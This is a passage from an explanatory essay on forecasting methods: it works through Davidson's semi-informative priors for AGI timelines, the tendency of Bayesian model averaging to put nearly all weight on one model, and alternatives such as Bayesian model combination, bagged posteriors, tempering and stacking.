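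In his model each attempt, or trial, has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. An "update rule" turns the failures so far into a chance for the next trial, and it has four inputs:

- The first-trial probability is the chance of success on the very first trial.
- The number of virtual successes controls how quickly failures lower that chance.
- The start date determines when to begin counting. Davidson mostly uses 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that is usually taken as the beginning of the field.
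- The definition of a trial can be a calendar year, or a fixed percentage increase in total research effort or in the compute used for AI.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and there are v virtual successes, the probability of success on the next trial after n failures is 1/(N + n/v). Epoch AI describes this in *Grokking semi informative priors* as a generalisation of Laplace's rule, which corresponds to N = 2 and v = 1.

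Davidson was unsure which rule to use, so he gave each an initial weight and multiplied it by the probability the rule had assigned to the failures so far. This probability is the rule's marginal likelihood. With v = 1 it is

(N − 1)/N × N/(N + 1) × … × (N + n − 2)/(N + n − 1) = (N − 1)/(N + n − 1),

because everything between the first numerator and the last denominator cancels.

A small version uses four rules that differ only in their first-trial probability, and each starts with a quarter of the weight. Each calendar year is a trial, so there are 64 failures by the end of 2020. The last column comes from applying the same formula to the 16 years from 2021 to 2036.

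| First-trial probability | Probability of 64 failures | Updated weight | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1.5% | 0.6% | 19.8% |
| 1/100 | 60.7% | 25.5% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 82.4% | 34.5% | 4.2% |
| 1/1,000 | 94.0% | 39.4% | 1.5% |

Updating the weights lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.6% to 4.4%. Nearly all of the change comes from a sharp fall in the weight on Laplace's rule, which implied a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. Davidson rejects the rule for that reason. Without it, equal weights on the other three rules would give 4.9%, and updating those weights would lower this only to 4.3%, because decades without AGI were fairly probable under all three.

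The failures also change the forecast within each rule. For the rule that starts at 1/100, they lower the yearly chance from 1% to 1/164, or 0.6%. For the rule that starts at 1/1,000, the chance barely falls, from 0.10% to 0.09%, because early success was already unlikely under that rule.

Davidson's full version gives weight to different definitions of a trial and to the possibility that AGI is impossible. If AGI is impossible, every trial will fail, so each failure adds weight to that hypothesis. If its weight starts at 10% and the failures had a probability of 80% under the other hypotheses combined, its weight rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 12%.

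| Case | Initial weights: years / researchers / compute / impossible | AGI by 2036 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% / 30% / 0% / 20% | 1% | 5% |
| Central | 30% / 30% / 30% / 10% | 8% | 20% |
| High | 10% / 40% / 40% / 10% | 18% | 35% |

Davidson set these weights by intuition. The cases also differ in their start dates and in their first-trial probabilities, which range from 1/1,000 to 1/100 for a calendar-year trial. He considers the first-trial probability the most important input, but calls his arguments for its value fairly weak. Defining trials by researchers or compute raises the forecast because he expected both to grow quickly, which would put more trials in the years before 2036.

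He treats each rule as a way to state a distribution over how much time, research or compute AGI will take. He thinks that distribution can be reasonable even if AI research doesn't consist of independent trials with a constant chance of success, and he doesn't claim that it does. His updated weights are therefore best read as how much he relies on different starting assumptions, and the formula keeps those weights consistent with the failures so far.

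## Why does Bayesian model averaging end up trusting one model?

In the liver-disease study, BMA spread its weight over many models because data from 304 patients were not enough to identify which variables predict death best. With enough patients, BMA would have put nearly all the weight on a single model, even if every model was false.

### Soft model selection

In 2000, Pedro Domingos tested BMA as a way to combine classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, and concluded that it puts too much weight on whichever classifier fits the training data best. *Turning Bayesian Model Averaging Into Bayesian Model Combination* (Monteith, Carroll and colleagues, 2011) reproduces his results for 26 data sets. On average, a single decision tree classified 76.9% of cases correctly, BMA 76.6%, and bagging 78.7%. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and gives every tree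 one vote.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, replied that these results should not be surprising. BMA forecasts by assuming that exactly one of the models generated all the data so far, which Minka calls "soft model selection". A weight of 60% therefore means a 60% chance that the model is the one that generated the data, and a different weight may give a better forecast. The weights are spread out only while there are too few data to tell the models apart.

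In Minka's example, points on a plane belong to class "o" if they lie inside at least two of three overlapping circles. Each circle also serves as a hypothesis, which assigns a point to "o" if the point lies inside that circle. An equal vote among the three is always right because the class is defined by majority, and at most one circle is wrong at any point. But BMA moves its weight to the topmost circle, which fits slightly better than the other two because the arrangement isn't quite symmetric. BMA's accuracy gets worse as the training set grows.

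Suppose, for example, that the top circle labels about 85% of points correctly and each of the others about 80%. To apply BMA, an analyst must specify the probability of a wrong label under each hypothesis, commonly as one fixed error rate, here 20%. Each extra correct answer then multiplies a circle's odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. After 1,000 points, the top circle has about 50 more correct answers than either of the others, so the odds favor it over each of them by about 4⁵⁰, or 10³⁰, to 1. BMA now labels about 85% of points correctly, while the equal vote labels all of them correctly.

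Minka points out that BMA will eventually put all its weight on the better of two hypotheses even when their error rates are 20% and 19.99%. In an example from Monteith and colleagues with only 100 cases, a classifier that gets 95 right receives 17 times the weight of one that gets 94 right, though a difference of one case could easily be luck.

### How fast the weight concentrates

Suppose two models with no parameters to fit forecast each of n independent observations. Every observation multiplies the odds between them by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. In logarithms,

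log(w₁/w₂) = log(prior odds) + Σ log[p₁(y_i)/p₂(y_i)].

If f is the true distribution, each term in the sum has an average value of

E[log p₁(y)] − E[log p₂(y)] = KL(f, p₂) − KL(f, p₁),

because E[log f(y)] appears in both divergences and cancels. Call this difference Δ. The sum then grows on average like nΔ, and the odds grow roughly like e^(nΔ). With Δ = 0.01 and equal prior probabilities, the typical results are:

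| Observations | Log odds | Odds | Weight of the better model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 73% |
| 300 | 3 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 22,000 to 1 | 99.995% |

A Δ of 0.01 means that the better model typically gives about 1% more probability to what happens. After 1,000 observations, that difference is enough for BMA to give the other model almost no weight, though few forecasters would ignore a model entirely because another was 1% better.

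Models with parameters behave in much the same way, with each model's divergence from the truth measured at its best-fitting parameter values. As the number of observations grows from 1,000 to 100,000, the BIC penalty for an extra parameter rises only from 3.5 to 5.8. With Δ = 0.01, nΔ rises from 10 to 1,000 over the same range, so the penalty soon stops mattering.

The derivation doesn't require either model to be true. Berk proved in 1966 that when all the models are wrong, the posterior concentrates on the one with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. A true model has zero divergence, so it ends up with all the weight, which is what a forecaster would want. But one model still ends up with all the weight when none is true, and the forecast then loses all its between-model uncertainty. For Models A and B, the standard deviation would fall from 16 years to 4 or 10, depending on which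 model got the weight.

How quickly one model gains most of the weight depends on how sharply the data distinguish the models. In the four-rule version of Davidson's model, 64 years without AGI favoured the rule starting at 1/1,000 over the rule starting at 1/100 by log odds of only 0.44.

Treating dependent observations as independent makes the weights concentrate too fast. If 1,000 data points are really 100 independent ones, each recorded ten times, the log odds in the table's last row should be 1, not 10, which means odds of 2.7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1. Monthly readings of a smooth trend carry a similar risk.

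### When the models are equally wrong

If two models are equally far from the truth, Δ is zero and the data favour neither. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (Yang and Zhu, 2018) shows with a simple example that BMA still doesn't leave the weights near one half.

A coin is fair, but the two candidate models assign heads a probability of 40% and 60%. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. The log odds therefore follow a random walk, moving up or down by 0.405 at every toss. Both directions are equally likely, but the typical distance from the start after n tosses grows like √n. After 1,000 tosses it is 0.405 × √1,000 = 12.8, which corresponds to odds of about 370,000 to 1 for one model or the other.

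For a model to get more than 99% of the weight, heads and tails need to differ by only 12, and the required difference stays the same however long the experiment runs. With more tosses, a difference that small becomes rare:

| Tosses | Chance that one model has more than 99% of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 73% |
| 10,000 | 91% |
| 100,000 | 97% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% |

Each model wins half the time, and the winner can change because the random walk can cross zero again. BMA starts with equal weights, which give the correct forecast of a 50% chance of heads. It then moves to a forecast of 40% or 60%, which loses an average of 0.020 in log score per toss.

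When one model is slightly better, the log odds have a drift of nΔ and a random spread of s√n, where Δ and s are the mean and standard deviation of a single term in the sum. The drift overtakes the spread only after about (s/Δ)² observations. But a weight of 99% requires log odds of only 4.6, which random variation alone can produce after about (4.6/s)² observations. If (4.6/s)² is much smaller than (s/Δ)², BMA gives one model nearly all the weight long before it can reliably pick the better one.

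Yang and Zhu write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". They illustrate this by changing the 40% model to 42%, which makes it the less wrong of the two. Here s is 0.36 and Δ is 0.0074, so high confidence becomes common after about 160 tosses, but the drift matches the spread only after about 2,400. At 1,000 tosses, the worse model gets more than 99% of the weight in 14.8% of data sets. This happens in over 1% of data sets at every length from 36 to 11,611 tosses.

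The problem disappears if the models are wrong in the same direction. Comparing 40% with 42% gives the same Δ of 0.0074, but s is only 0.04 because the two forecasts are similar. The drift overtakes the spread after about 30 tosses, when neither model has gained much weight. The problem arises when models are nearly equal in quality but disagree strongly about individual outcomes.

Minka's two classifiers are an extreme case. Suppose they disagree on 10% of cases and the assumed error rate is again 20%. After 10,000 cases, the better classifier is expected to lead by one correct answer, with a standard deviation of 32. A lead of 20 in either direction is therefore ordinary, yet it gives odds of about a trillion to one in favor of whichever classifier is ahead. The better classifier has roughly a 51% chance of being ahead, and raising that chance to 98% would take about 40 million cases.

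Yang and Zhu also describe a milder problem, which arises when the best-fitting versions of two models coincide. Suppose a scale is accurate, but under one model it reads too low by some unknown amount, and under the other it reads too high. The best estimate of the error is close to zero under both. BMA's weight on the first model then varies from one large data set to another like a random number between 0 and 1. The problem is milder because the two models make almost the same forecast. If both models also overstate the precision of individual measurements, the weight tends to be close to 0 or 1.

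### Evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu wanted to explain a problem in biology, where Bayesian methods often give one model nearly all the probability. Biologists infer how species are related by treating each possible family tree as a model of the species' DNA. The first Bayesian calculation of this kind used 739 DNA sites from five species of great apes and gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Probabilities of 100% have since become so common that researchers often report only the lower ones.

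Some of this certainty must be false, because analysts can get conflicting trees from the same data by changing their assumptions about how DNA evolves. *Bayesian and maximum likelihood phylogenetic analyses of protein sequence data* (Mar, Harlow and Ragan, 2005) had already reported that the Bayesian probability of a grouping reached 100% when the grouping appeared in only about 80% of trees built from resampled data.

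In one set of simulations, Yang and Zhu generated DNA for four species that all split from a common ancestor at the same moment. They compared three trees, each pairing the species differently, so all three were equally wrong. The analysis also assumed that every DNA site changes at the same rate, while the simulated rates varied. As their theory predicted, one tree ended up with almost all the probability, and each of the three did so about a third of the time.

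They also tried a case in which one of the three trees was correct, though two of its branching events came close together. The models were misspecified only in their shared assumption about rates of change. With 10,000 sites, the analysis gave the true tree a probability below 1% in 25.0% of data sets, and gave a wrong tree a probability above 99% in 16.6%. With enough data the analysis does settle on the true tree, but misleading results were too common throughout the range from 1,000 to 100,000 sites. This is worrying for any set of models that share a simplification, because the correct tree was among the candidates.

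Another explanation for the false certainty is that neighbouring DNA sites evolve together, so analysts overcount their evidence. Yang and Zhu doubt that this is the main cause. If it were, the problem should be worse in protein-coding genes, where sites depend on each other more, but non-coding regions give more extreme probabilities. Non-coding regions also contain more information, so the comparison doesn't rule out overcounting as a contributing cause.

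### Nine models of the economy

In *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020), Oelrich, Ding and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in published research. One example is a model of the US economy that Smets and Wouters published in 2007 and that central banks commonly build on. It describes seven economic data series as the result of decisions by households and firms. Smets and Wouters compared their base version with eight variants, each with certain parameters fixed. Their published marginal likelihoods imply a weight of 0.99 for one variant and 0.01 for the base version.

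Oelrich and colleagues tested how much this result depended on the particular run of data. They built 1,000 artificial histories by drawing blocks of consecutive observations from the real one, which preserves much of the dependence between neighbouring periods, and recalculated the weights for each. In 35% of these histories a single model got more than 0.99 of the weight, but which model it was varied among five. In a large share of them, a variant with almost no weight in the original analysis got more than 0.9. Smets and Wouters don't seem to have relied on the 0.99 weight, since they used the base version for the rest of their article.

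A forecaster who knows that a slightly different sample would have produced equal certainty about another model has good reason not to bet at 99 to 1. This is true even though a Bayesian would be right, in a strict sense, to object that the weights should depend only on the history that happened, not on artificial ones.

The second example is a study that scanned people while they listened to intelligible speech and compared models in which the sound signal enters different brain regions. It gave one region a probability of 1.00. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the 25 participants and often got the same answer, but in a noticeable share of samples a different region received a probability near 1. Inconclusive results were rare.

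### Three causes of overconfidence

To find out when this happens, Oelrich and colleagues worked out how much the log odds vary between data sets when two linear regressions compete. In the simplest case, both regressions assume the same known error variance, and the variance of the log odds is

rD + r²U/2.

Each of the three quantities is a cause of overconfidence:

- D measures how differently the two models approximate the truth. It is the sum of the squared differences between their best predictions, divided by the error variance they assume.
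- U measures the flexibility that the models don't share. With vague priors it is roughly the number of parameters that only one of them has.
- r is the true error variance divided by the one the models assume. It exceeds 1 when the models underestimate the variability of the data.

Suppose there are 100 observations, the models' best predictions typically differ by half a standard deviation, and four parameters are not shared between the models. If the assumed variance is right, D is 25 and the variance of the log odds is 25 + 2 = 27. The standard deviation is 5.2, so chance alone can easily multiply or divide the odds by 180. If the predictions differ by a full standard deviation, that factor rises to about 24,000. If they differ by half a standard deviation but the true variance is twice the assumed one, the factor is about 2,000.

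The formula doesn't include how wrong the models are, but very wrong models can differ more from each other. The result supports Draper's preference for continuous expansion, in which every model has close neighbours. It also complicates his advice to include models from the corners of the range of possibilities. Oelrich and colleagues think this works if an analyst can fill the space between the corners with many models, but that a few widely separated models are likely to get overconfident weights. A compute-based model and a base-rate model of AI arrival would likely have this problem if there were enough data to weight them by BMA.

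The prior can also make the weights change more abruptly. *Consistency of Bayes factors for linear models* (2025) compares five standard priors for regression coefficients. With few predictors, they give similar model probabilities. As the number of predictors grows, two of the priors make a model's probability jump from almost 0 to almost 1 over a very narrow range of data, while the other three change it more gradually.

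### Is BMA at fault?

Minka says BMA's only flaw is "the belief that it is an algorithm for model combination". On this view, Domingos wanted to combine classifiers but used a method for inferring which one had generated the data.

Yang and Zhu consider a similar defence, that extreme weights are a "user error" because the analyst left the true model off the list. Adding a fair coin to their example would fix it. They accept that the defence may be legitimate but find it unhelpful in practice. Biologists have spent three decades improving their models of DNA evolution and still don't have a true one. The equivalent of adding the fair coin would be to add trees in which several species split at once. Such trees may be biologically implausible, and adding them makes the results depend heavily on the prior.

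Both sides have a point, but the defence is little help in an M-open problem, where nobody can add the true model and a forecaster can judge the weights only by the resulting forecasts.

A more recent justification of Bayesian updating makes it easier to see what goes wrong. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews work showing that the posterior is the solution to an optimisation problem that makes sense even if every model is false. Written for model weights q_k, the problem is to minimise

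−Σ q_k log p(y | M_k) + KL(q, prior).

The first term is a weighted average of the models' separate scores, so it is highest when all the weight is on the best model. The second term penalises weights that stray from the prior. As data accumulate, the first term grows while the penalty doesn't, and the weight ends up on one model. The formula doesn't include the score of the mixture itself. For the fair coin, both models score −0.714 per toss on average, so any weighted average of their scores is also −0.714, even though the equal mixture scores −0.693.

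Putting all the weight on one false model also means relying on its estimates of uncertainty. In an example from *Robust Bayesian Inference for Unnormalized Models with Mixed-Domain Data* (2026), a model assumes that data are only a quarter as spread out as they really are. With enough data, its estimate of the centre is still right, but its 95% intervals for the centre contain the true value only about 56% of the time. The analyst can't see this problem in the output. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (2025) points out that the large-sample formula for a Bayesian posterior is the same whether the model is right or wrong.

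### Averaging over combinations

Minka's own remedy is to keep Bayesian averaging but change the list of hypotheses. Instead of assuming that one model generated the data, the analyst assumes that some weighted combination did, and puts a prior on the weights. The forecast is then

p(ỹ | y) = Σ_e p(ỹ | e) p(e | y),

where each e is a complete set of weights for the models. Monteith and colleagues call this Bayesian model combination. The posterior still concentrates as data accumulate, but it concentrates on the best combination. (Stacking also looks for the best combination, by a different method.)

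For the fair coin, a combination with weight w on the 60% model gives heads a probability of 0.4 + 0.2w. If all values of w are equally likely before the first toss, the posterior for w concentrates around one half, with a standard deviation of about 2.5/√n after a large number n of tosses. After 1,000 tosses the standard deviation is about 0.08, so w is probably between 0.34 and 0.66, and more tosses narrow that range around one half.

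Monteith and colleagues tested the idea on 50 data sets, including the 26 that Domingos had used. They trained ten decision trees on each and gave every tree a raw weight of 1, 2 or 3, which produced 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, all equally probable at the start. In a second version, they drew the same number of combinations at random and steered later draws towards the weights that had worked best. They also tested boosting, which trains each new tree mainly on cases that earlier trees got wrong.

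| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BMA | 81.6% |
| Single tree | 82.4% |
| Bagging | 82.8% |
| Boosting | 83.6% |
| Model combination, fixed list of weights | 83.9% |
| Model combination, random draws | 84.0% |

Both versions of model combination were statistically significantly better than BMA and the single tree, but neither was significantly better than boosting. Three data sets on which BMA did very badly account for about half of the average gap between it and the first version of model combination. On one of them, the yeast data, BMA was right 31% of the time and model combination 60%. On most of the other data sets, the two were within a few points of each other. The experiment measured how often classifications were correct, not how good the probabilities were, so it is only indirect evidence about combining forecast distributions.

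They also built a test in which BMA ought to do well, using a type of neural network whose layers each learn the whole function. Only one layer could reproduce the target exactly. BMA's error rate was 0.006, compared with 0.071 for weighting the layers equally. This fits Minka's account, because here one hypothesis was responsible for all the data. A Bayesian method that trained the layers jointly did about as well, with an error rate of 0.002.

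### Averaging over resampled data

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, keep BMA's list of models but average the BMA weights over about 100 resampled data sets. Each data set is drawn from the original with replacement, so some observations appear several times and others not at all. A model that wins only because of a few observations that happen to favor it will lose in many of the resamples.

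For two equally wrong models, BMA's weight on the first provably tends to 0 or 1, each with probability one half. The weight can also be averaged over resamples of the data. If the resamples are as large as the original data set, the averaged weight is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If they grow more slowly than the data but faster than the square root of the number of observations, it tends to one half. When one model is better by two standard deviations of the log odds, BMA puts nearly all the weight on the worse one in about 1 in 50 data sets, whereas the averaged weight on the better model falls below 10% in only about 7 in 100,000.

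Huggins and Miller suggest a default resample size of N^0.95 for N observations, or N^0.75 if the models are clearly wrong and data are plentiful. For 1,000 observations, these sizes are about 710 and 180. The method is somewhat too cautious when one of the models is true. The theory assumes independent observations, and Huggins and Miller leave time series for later work, so it is of limited use for forecasting trends.

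Tempering is a simpler way to slow BMA's concentration on one model. Jewson describes it for the parameters of a single model, where the analyst raises the likelihood to a power below 1 before applying Bayes' rule. Doing the same to marginal likelihoods multiplies the log odds between models by that power. A power of 0.1 would turn odds of 22,000 to 1 into 2.7 to 1. But if the power stays fixed, ten times as much data brings back the original odds, so tempering only delays the concentration.

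Suppose the fair coin gives 520 heads in 1,000 tosses, which is unremarkable, since more than a fifth of such experiments are at least that uneven. Starting from equal weights, the methods give approximately these results:

| Method | Weight on the 60% model | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|
| BMA | over 99.9999% | 60% |
| Average over resamples of 1,000 | 90% | 58% |
| Tempering with a power of 0.1 | 84% | 57% |
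| Average over resamples of 180 | 70% | 54% |
| Model combination | 60% | 52% |

Resampling and tempering make the weights less extreme, but only model combination optimizes them for forecast accuracy. This example favors model combination because the true chance of heads lies between the two models' forecasts. If the true chance were 70%, every method in the table would end up close to 60%, the highest forecast any mixture of the two models can give, and only a new model could fix the error.

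Statisticians are still developing alternatives. The usual ratio of marginal likelihoods ignores the uncertainty in the data, so Egidi (2026), in *Stochastic Bayes factors*, compares models on replicated data sets as well as the observed one. He reports better robustness and predictive reliability in simulations and real applications. *Concentration and Calibration in Predictive Bayesian Inference* (2026) suggests adapting Huggins and Miller's resampling to methods that work directly with forecasts of future data, without an explicit prior, but only as a hypothesis about how to get reliable intervals from a wrong model.

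## How does stacking choose weights, and when does it do better?

Stacking chooses weights based on how well the mixture predicts, whereas BMA weights each model by how well it predicts on its own. Under stacking, a model can therefore receive weight because it predicts well where another predicts badly, and none of the models has to be true.

### From point forecasts to whole distributions

Stacking began as a way to improve single-number predictions. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, proposed training several prediction methods on part of the data, then training a second-level method on their predictions for the rest. The second-level method learns how the others tend to err and corrects for it. Wolpert concluded that people should use some version of stacking for almost any real-world prediction problem.

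In 1996 the statistician Leo Breiman studied a simpler second level, a weighted average. Let f_k^(−i) be model k's prediction of observation y_i after fitting to all the other observations. The weights are the ones that minimise

Σ_i (y_i − Σ_k w_k f_k^(−i))², with every w_k ≥ 0.

For point predictions, the weights don't have to sum to one. Le and Clarke give an example with two models, each containing one of two unrelated predictors. If both predictors matter, the right prediction is the sum of the two models' predictions. Weights that sum to one give each model a half, so the combined prediction is half the size it should be. In a mixture of distributions, the weights do have to sum to one, because the mixture's probabilities must sum to one.

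Squared error also ignores a forecast's spread, which stacking methods only later came to use. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* (1999) found that stacked classifiers did best when the second level used each classifier's confidence as well as its predicted category. In economics, *“Optimal” combination of density forecasts* (Hall and Mitchell, 2004) proposed using data to set the weights on whole forecast distributions. *Optimal prediction pools* (Geweke and Amisano, 2011) worked out the properties of such mixtures under the log score. Yao and colleagues then extended stacking to Bayesian predictive distributions in general and provided a fast way to compute the scores it needs.

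### The weights that score best

Write p_k(y_i | y_−i) for the density that model k gives to observation i after fitting to the others. Stacking chooses the weights that maximise

(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i | y_−i), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ w_k = 1.

The sum over models is inside the logarithm, so the formula scores the mixture. Yao and colleagues also allow other proper scoring rules.

Suppose one model always gives an event an 80% chance, another always gives it 20%, and the event happens in 6 of 10 trials. Neither model has parameters to fit, so leaving out a trial doesn't change its forecast. With a weight of w on the 80% model, the mixture's forecast is 0.2 + 0.6w and its total log score is

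6 log(0.2 + 0.6w) + 4 log(0.8 − 0.6w).

This is highest when the forecast equals the observed frequency of 60%, which makes w = 2/3.

Under BMA, each success multiplies the odds in favour of the 80% model by four, and each failure divides them by four. With equal priors, two more successes than failures give odds of 16 to 1, so BMA puts 16/17, or 94%, on the 80% model and forecasts 76%. If the event happens in 60 of 100 trials, the odds become 4²⁰, about a trillion to one, and BMA forecasts 80%. Stacking still puts 2/3 on the 80% model and forecasts 60%. On those 100 trials, the average log score is −0.67 for stacking's forecast and −0.78 for BMA's.

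Finding the weights is easy even with many models. Geweke and Amisano point out that the log score is a concave function of the weights, which means there are no false peaks where a search could get stuck. One simple method starts with equal weights and repeatedly multiplies each weight by the average of

p_k(y_i | y_−i) / (the mixture's density at y_i).

In the example, the equal mixture forecasts 50%. The ratio for the 80% model is 1.6 for each success and 0.4 for each failure. It averages 1.12, so the model's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.56. The next two steps raise the weight to 0.60 and 0.62, and it approaches 2/3. At the solution, the ratio averages exactly one for every model with positive weight.

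### Predicting each observation from the rest

Each model has to be scored on its predictions of data it has not seen, because a flexible model can fit almost any record. For example, the invented company reached its research goal in four years out of five. The fixed model gave every year a 50% chance. The flexible model, which starts with all chances equally likely, gives 5/7, or 71%, after fitting to all five years. If each year's score came from that fit, stacking would put 100% of the weight on the flexible model.

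With one year left out at a time, the flexible model looks less impressive. If the missing year is a success, the other four contain three successes, and Laplace's rule gives 4/6 for the missing one. If the missing year is the failure, the other four are all successes, and the model gives failure a probability of only 1/6. The fixed model gives 1/2 every time. Stacking therefore maximises

4 log(1/2 + w/6) + log(1/2 − w/3),

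where w is the weight on the flexible model. The answer is w = 0.6, and the forecast for the sixth year is 63%. BMA gave the flexible model 52% and forecast 61%.

Exact leave-one-out prediction means fitting every model once per observation. One of Yao and colleagues' examples has eight models and 3,020 households, which would take 24,160 fits. They avoid this with importance sampling, which needs only one fit of each model. Suppose a simulation has drawn S parameter values θ_s from a model's posterior given all the data. Removing y_i from the data divides the posterior at each value by p(y_i | θ_s), so draws that explained y_i well should now count for less. Reweighting the draws accordingly gives

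p(y_i | y_−i) ≈ 1 / [(1/S) Σ_s 1/p(y_i | θ_s)].

For the company's successes, the average of 1/θ over the flexible model's posterior is 1.5, and 1/1.5 is the 4/6 found above. For the failure, the average of 1/(1 − θ) is 6, which gives 1/6.

The second average is difficult to estimate from random draws because a few draws with θ close to 1 produce enormous ratios, and the variance of the ratios is infinite. Yao and colleagues therefore fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest 20% of the ratios and replace them with smoothed values from the curve. The curve's shape parameter also indicates how far to trust the result. When it exceeds 0.7, they refit the model without that observation. For the company's failure, the shape parameter's theoretical value is 0.5, so the shortcut should be usable.

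For time series, each held-out forecast should use only earlier data. Leaving out one observation at a time is not suitable for a trend, because the model could use later months to predict an earlier one.

### Why a poor model can earn weight

A model's stacking weight does not measure its quality. In theory, BMA's weight on one of the models approaches one as data accumulate, but Geweke and Amisano show that the best mixture usually gives positive weight to several. In their example, which combines six models of returns on the S&P 500 share index, even models that are clearly inferior by the usual scores receive positive weight.

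A bad model can be useful on the rare occasions when the good one fails. Suppose a market has a crash on 5% of days. One model always gives a crash a 1% chance and another always gives it 50%. The first has an average log score of −0.24 and the second −0.69. But the best mixture still gives the second model 8% of the weight, which raises the forecast chance of a crash to 5% and the average score to −0.20.

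Geweke and Amisano also found that a model can have positive weight in a mixture and lose all of it when the forecaster removes a *different* model. Suppose low, medium and high outcomes are equally common, and three models give them these probabilities:

| Model | Low | Medium | High | Weight with all three | Weight without the second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 30% | 48% | 100% |
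| Second | 0% | 20% | 80% | 24% | – |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 0% | 29% | 0% |

The third model gets 29% of the weight because it offsets the second model's overestimate of how often high outcomes occur. If the second model is removed, the third model's weight falls to zero, because including it would only make high outcomes look too rare. That drop is hard to explain if the 29% is read as the third model's probability of being true, or even as a measure of its general reliability.

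Yao and colleagues give a milder example with real data, in which models predicted which of 3,020 households living near arsenic-contaminated wells in Bangladesh would switch to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a model with flexible curves for distance and arsenic level. It also gave 9% to a plain logistic regression, although the flexible model contains it as a special case. The flexible model behaved oddly at very short distances, and mixing in the simpler model reduced the problem slightly.

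### Simulations by Yao and colleagues

In their first test, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, or N(3.4, 1). The eight candidates have the same standard deviation but means of 1, 2, and so on up to 8, so none matches the true distribution. As the sample grows, BMA concentrates its weight on N(3, 1), the nearest candidate, while stacking converges to a combination. With unlimited data, the best mixture puts about 62% of the weight on N(3, 1) and 38% on N(4, 1). Its KL divergence from the truth is about 0.01, compared with 0.08 for N(3, 1) alone.

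Yao and colleagues drew samples of 3 to 200 observations, repeated the experiment 500 times, and scored each method on new data. Stacking had a better log score than BMA at all but the smallest sample sizes. They also tried Breiman's approach of matching only the mean. It predicted the mean well but gave strange distributions, because many different sets of weights can produce the same mean. For instance, a mixture with 60% on N(3, 1) and 40% on N(4, 1) has a mean of 3.4 and a standard deviation of 1.1, while one with 60% on N(1, 1) and 40% on N(7, 1) has the same mean but a standard deviation of 3.1. Stacking whole distributions predicted the mean almost as well as stacking means did.

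The next tests used regressions in which the outcome depended weakly on each of 15 predictors, with samples of 5 to 200 observations. In the M-open version, each of 15 models contained a single predictor. Stacking did better than every other method tested, including BMA, apparently even in small samples. BMA did better than choosing one model, but this advantage disappeared in larger samples as BMA shifted its weight to a single regression.

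In the M-closed version, the first model contained one predictor, the second contained two, and so on up to the true model with all 15. With larger samples, stacking and most of the other methods put almost all the weight on the true model. BMA did not, and it scored much worse, even though this setting should suit it. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the priors for the coefficients, which were wide compared with the small true effects, so BMA penalised each added predictor heavily. With enough data BMA should also concentrate its weight on the true model, but 200 observations were not enough in this test.

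A forecaster could also fit the models and their weights together, as one large mixture model. Yao and colleagues tried this with three regressions and samples of 4 to 50 observations. It took about 30 times as long as stacking and gave worse forecasts in every case, because there was too little data for such a complex model. They still prefer a larger model when one is practical, and recommend stacking for models that are hard to combine into one.

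### Where BMA does better

BMA can do better when one model is close to true, because its weights shift to that model more quickly as data arrive. The table shows this trade-off for the two models that forecast 80% and 20%. It gives the average log score lost on the next trial, compared with knowing the true chance, across all possible records of ten trials.

| True chance of the event | BMA | Stacking |
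|---|---|---|
| 80%, so one model is true | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| 60%, so neither is true | 0.115 | 0.048 |

If one model is true, stacking's loss is about twice BMA's, because stacking moves the forecast toward the observed frequency even when random variation has shifted that frequency away from 80%. If neither model is true, BMA's loss is more than twice stacking's. With 100 trials and a true probability of 60%, stacking's loss falls to about 0.005, while BMA's stays near 0.11.

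Clarke (2003), in *Comparing Bayes Model Averaging and Stacking*, found a similar pattern in regressions. His first example has 100 observations and three candidate models, each with three predictors that the others don't contain. He varied which predictors actually affected the outcome and measured the squared error of the combined coefficients.

| What the true model contains | BMA | Stacking |
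|---|---|---|
| The predictors of one candidate | 0.03 | 0.043 |
| Four predictors, taken from all three candidates | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| Three from two of the candidates, one from none | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Two from one candidate, two from none | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Stacking did better when the true model combined parts of several candidates. BMA did slightly better in the last row, where only one candidate was relevant and the missing predictors acted much like noise.

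In another example, the true model, a sum of three predictors, was on the list. BMA's error was 0.043, and the best of four versions of stacking had an error of 0.045. Clarke then raised one predictor to the power 0.8 and another to the power 1.2, so the true model was no longer on the list. BMA's error rose to 6.25 and the best stacking version's to 4.53. With a different list of models, the errors in the altered problem were much closer, at 6.17 for stacking and 6.25 for BMA. These comparisons somewhat favor stacking, because Clarke picks the best of its four versions after seeing the results, while BMA had only one version.

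How wrong the models could be before stacking beat BMA depended on what they left out. Clarke took problems where the list had a model for every subset of four predictors and added a term of varying size that none of the models included. When the missing term was a square root, one version of stacking had 2.4 times BMA's error if the term was small, but 0.7 times if it was large. When the missing term was a square, BMA remained ahead at every size. He concludes that BMA is better if the models on the list can approximate the missing part and stacking is better otherwise, but he has no general rule for telling in advance which case applies.

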